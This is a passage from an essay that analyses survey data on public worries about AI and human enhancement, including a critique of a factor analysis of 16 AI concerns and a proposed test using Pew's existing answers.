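This could help explain why YouGov found far more support for brain implants than Pew did (49% against 13%), but it can't be the whole reason, because only 19% of the people in Pew's survey who had heard of brain chips thought them a good idea. The wording probably mattered more. Pew described chips that would help people think faster, while people asked about a "brain-machine interface" might also have thought of a paralysed patient moving a robotic arm, a use that most people in Pew's survey supported.

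Many people wanted the government to invest in AI even though they weren't sure AI would do good. Of those who had heard of AI, 59% called government investment in it at least somewhat important, but only 37% expected AI to be good for society. Some may have wanted investment because of competition with other countries. Whatever their reasons, their answers about harm would not reliably predict how fast they wanted AI to develop.

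YouGov also asked directly about AI catastrophe. Of the whole sample, 17% were very concerned and 32% somewhat concerned that computers more intelligent than people might attack humanity. The total, 49%, is far higher than the roughly 3% who had told Pew in their own words that AI's growing power was their main worry. Chatbots may have changed some minds between the two surveys, but it is also much easier to agree that a danger is concerning than to think of it unprompted. In YouGov's sample, 27% believed that computers were already more intelligent than people, so they almost certainly weren't thinking of superintelligence as safety advocates understand it.

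YouGov also asked people how they buy technology products, which could help test whether worry about AI is part of a wider reluctance to use new technology. Of those surveyed, 35% said they replace products only when they break or go wrong, while 16% said they look out for new ones or buy them as soon as they appear. YouGov breaks the answers down by sex, age, race, party, vote, income and region, but a test would need a table comparing how these two groups felt about an attack by intelligent computers.

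### One factor behind sixteen worries

One study of worries about AI used each participant's individual answers, which are needed to tell whether people who hold one opinion also tend to hold another. Travis M.'s *Study Report*, an article for the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey of 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems, including job losses, scams, biased algorithms, armed drones and superintelligence, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). They worried most about misinformation and least, by a wide margin, that AI systems might suffer.

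Every pair of worries correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried about superintelligence also tended to worry about misinformation and about AI taking jobs. This is one reason to doubt that a question about general concern can identify members of the public who resemble safety advocates.

Travis M. then used factor analysis, a method of finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why many answers go together. For example, pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others, and a single general ability could account for much of that pattern. In the AI survey, one factor accounted for about half of all the variation in the answers.

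That result follows almost directly from the average correlation. If *k* questions all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest factor accounts for a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

With 16 questions and an average correlation of 0.48, the largest factor accounts for 8.2/16, or 51%, of the variance. If the answers were unrelated, it would account for one-sixteenth, or about 6%. The average correlation and the factor's share are therefore nearly the same finding, so the large factor isn't separate evidence for a general worry about AI.

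It is also unclear what the factor measures. Someone might give high answers to all 16 questions because they distrust AI specifically, because they distrust new technology in general, or because they are anxious about most things. Since all the questions were about AI, each explanation would produce the same pattern. Some people may also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament may have done with small probabilities.

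Questions about another technology would help to separate these explanations. If the researchers had added 16 similar questions about gene editing, and those answers also correlated with one another at 0.48, the better-supported explanation would depend on how strongly worries about AI correlated with worries about gene editing.

| Correlation between an AI worry and a gene-editing worry (assumed) | Share of variation from the largest factor | Share from the second factor |
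|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.24 | 38% | 14% |
| 0.48 | 50% | 2% |

In the first row, people's attitudes to the two technologies are unrelated. In the last row, a single attitude covers both, so one of a person's worries about AI predicts their worry about gene editing as accurately as it predicts their other worries about AI. The 16 AI questions alone would give the same results in all three rows.

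A single large factor would still not prove that the attitude was about technology, because it could also come from general anxiety or a habit of choosing high numbers on any question. The researchers would also need to ask about dangers such as floods or burglary, to see whether anxious people worried just as much about those. Questions about the benefits of AI would help identify people who habitually choose high numbers, since they would appear hopeful there.

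The study is weak evidence that the public's worries about AI and enhancement have partly different sources. Travis M. tested whether age, education, income, politics, religiosity and several other traits predicted a person's average worry about AI. Only being a woman and being spiritual had noticeable effects, both small, and all the traits together explained just 8% of the variation. Religiosity had no noticeable effect, although it sharply divided Pew's sample on enhancement. If that holds more widely, much of the opposition to enhancement comes from beliefs that hardly affect how worried people are about AI. But the sample was only 403 people, and religiosity overlaps with spirituality, so the analysis may have attributed some of one trait's effect to the other.

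### A test with answers that already exist

The half of Pew's sample that answered about uses of AI also answered the questions about technology in general, AI in general and the six enhancements, which allows a rough test of Hanson's theory. A researcher could check whether, among people who thought technology had been mostly good for society, those concerned about AI were less excited about enhancement than the others, then repeat this for people who thought technology's effects were equally good and bad. If people concerned about AI were less excited in the sample as a whole but not within these groups, a general attitude to technology would be the likely explanation. If the difference remained within each group, AI and enhancement would probably have something more specific in common. Rainie and colleagues' published tables break down excitement about enhancement by sex, education and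 religion, but not by concern about AI.

Even a strong link between the underlying attitudes could look weak in such a test, because a single question measures an attitude imperfectly. In the Clearer Thinking study, a correlation of 0.48 between questions implies that each answer correlated at about 0.69 (the square root of 0.48) with the general worry behind it. If attitudes to AI and to enhancement correlate at 0.5, and one question measures each of them about that well, the two answers would correlate at only about 0.24 (0.5 × 0.69 × 0.69). Averaging a person's answers about all six enhancements would better measure their attitude to enhancement, but Pew asked only one general question about AI.
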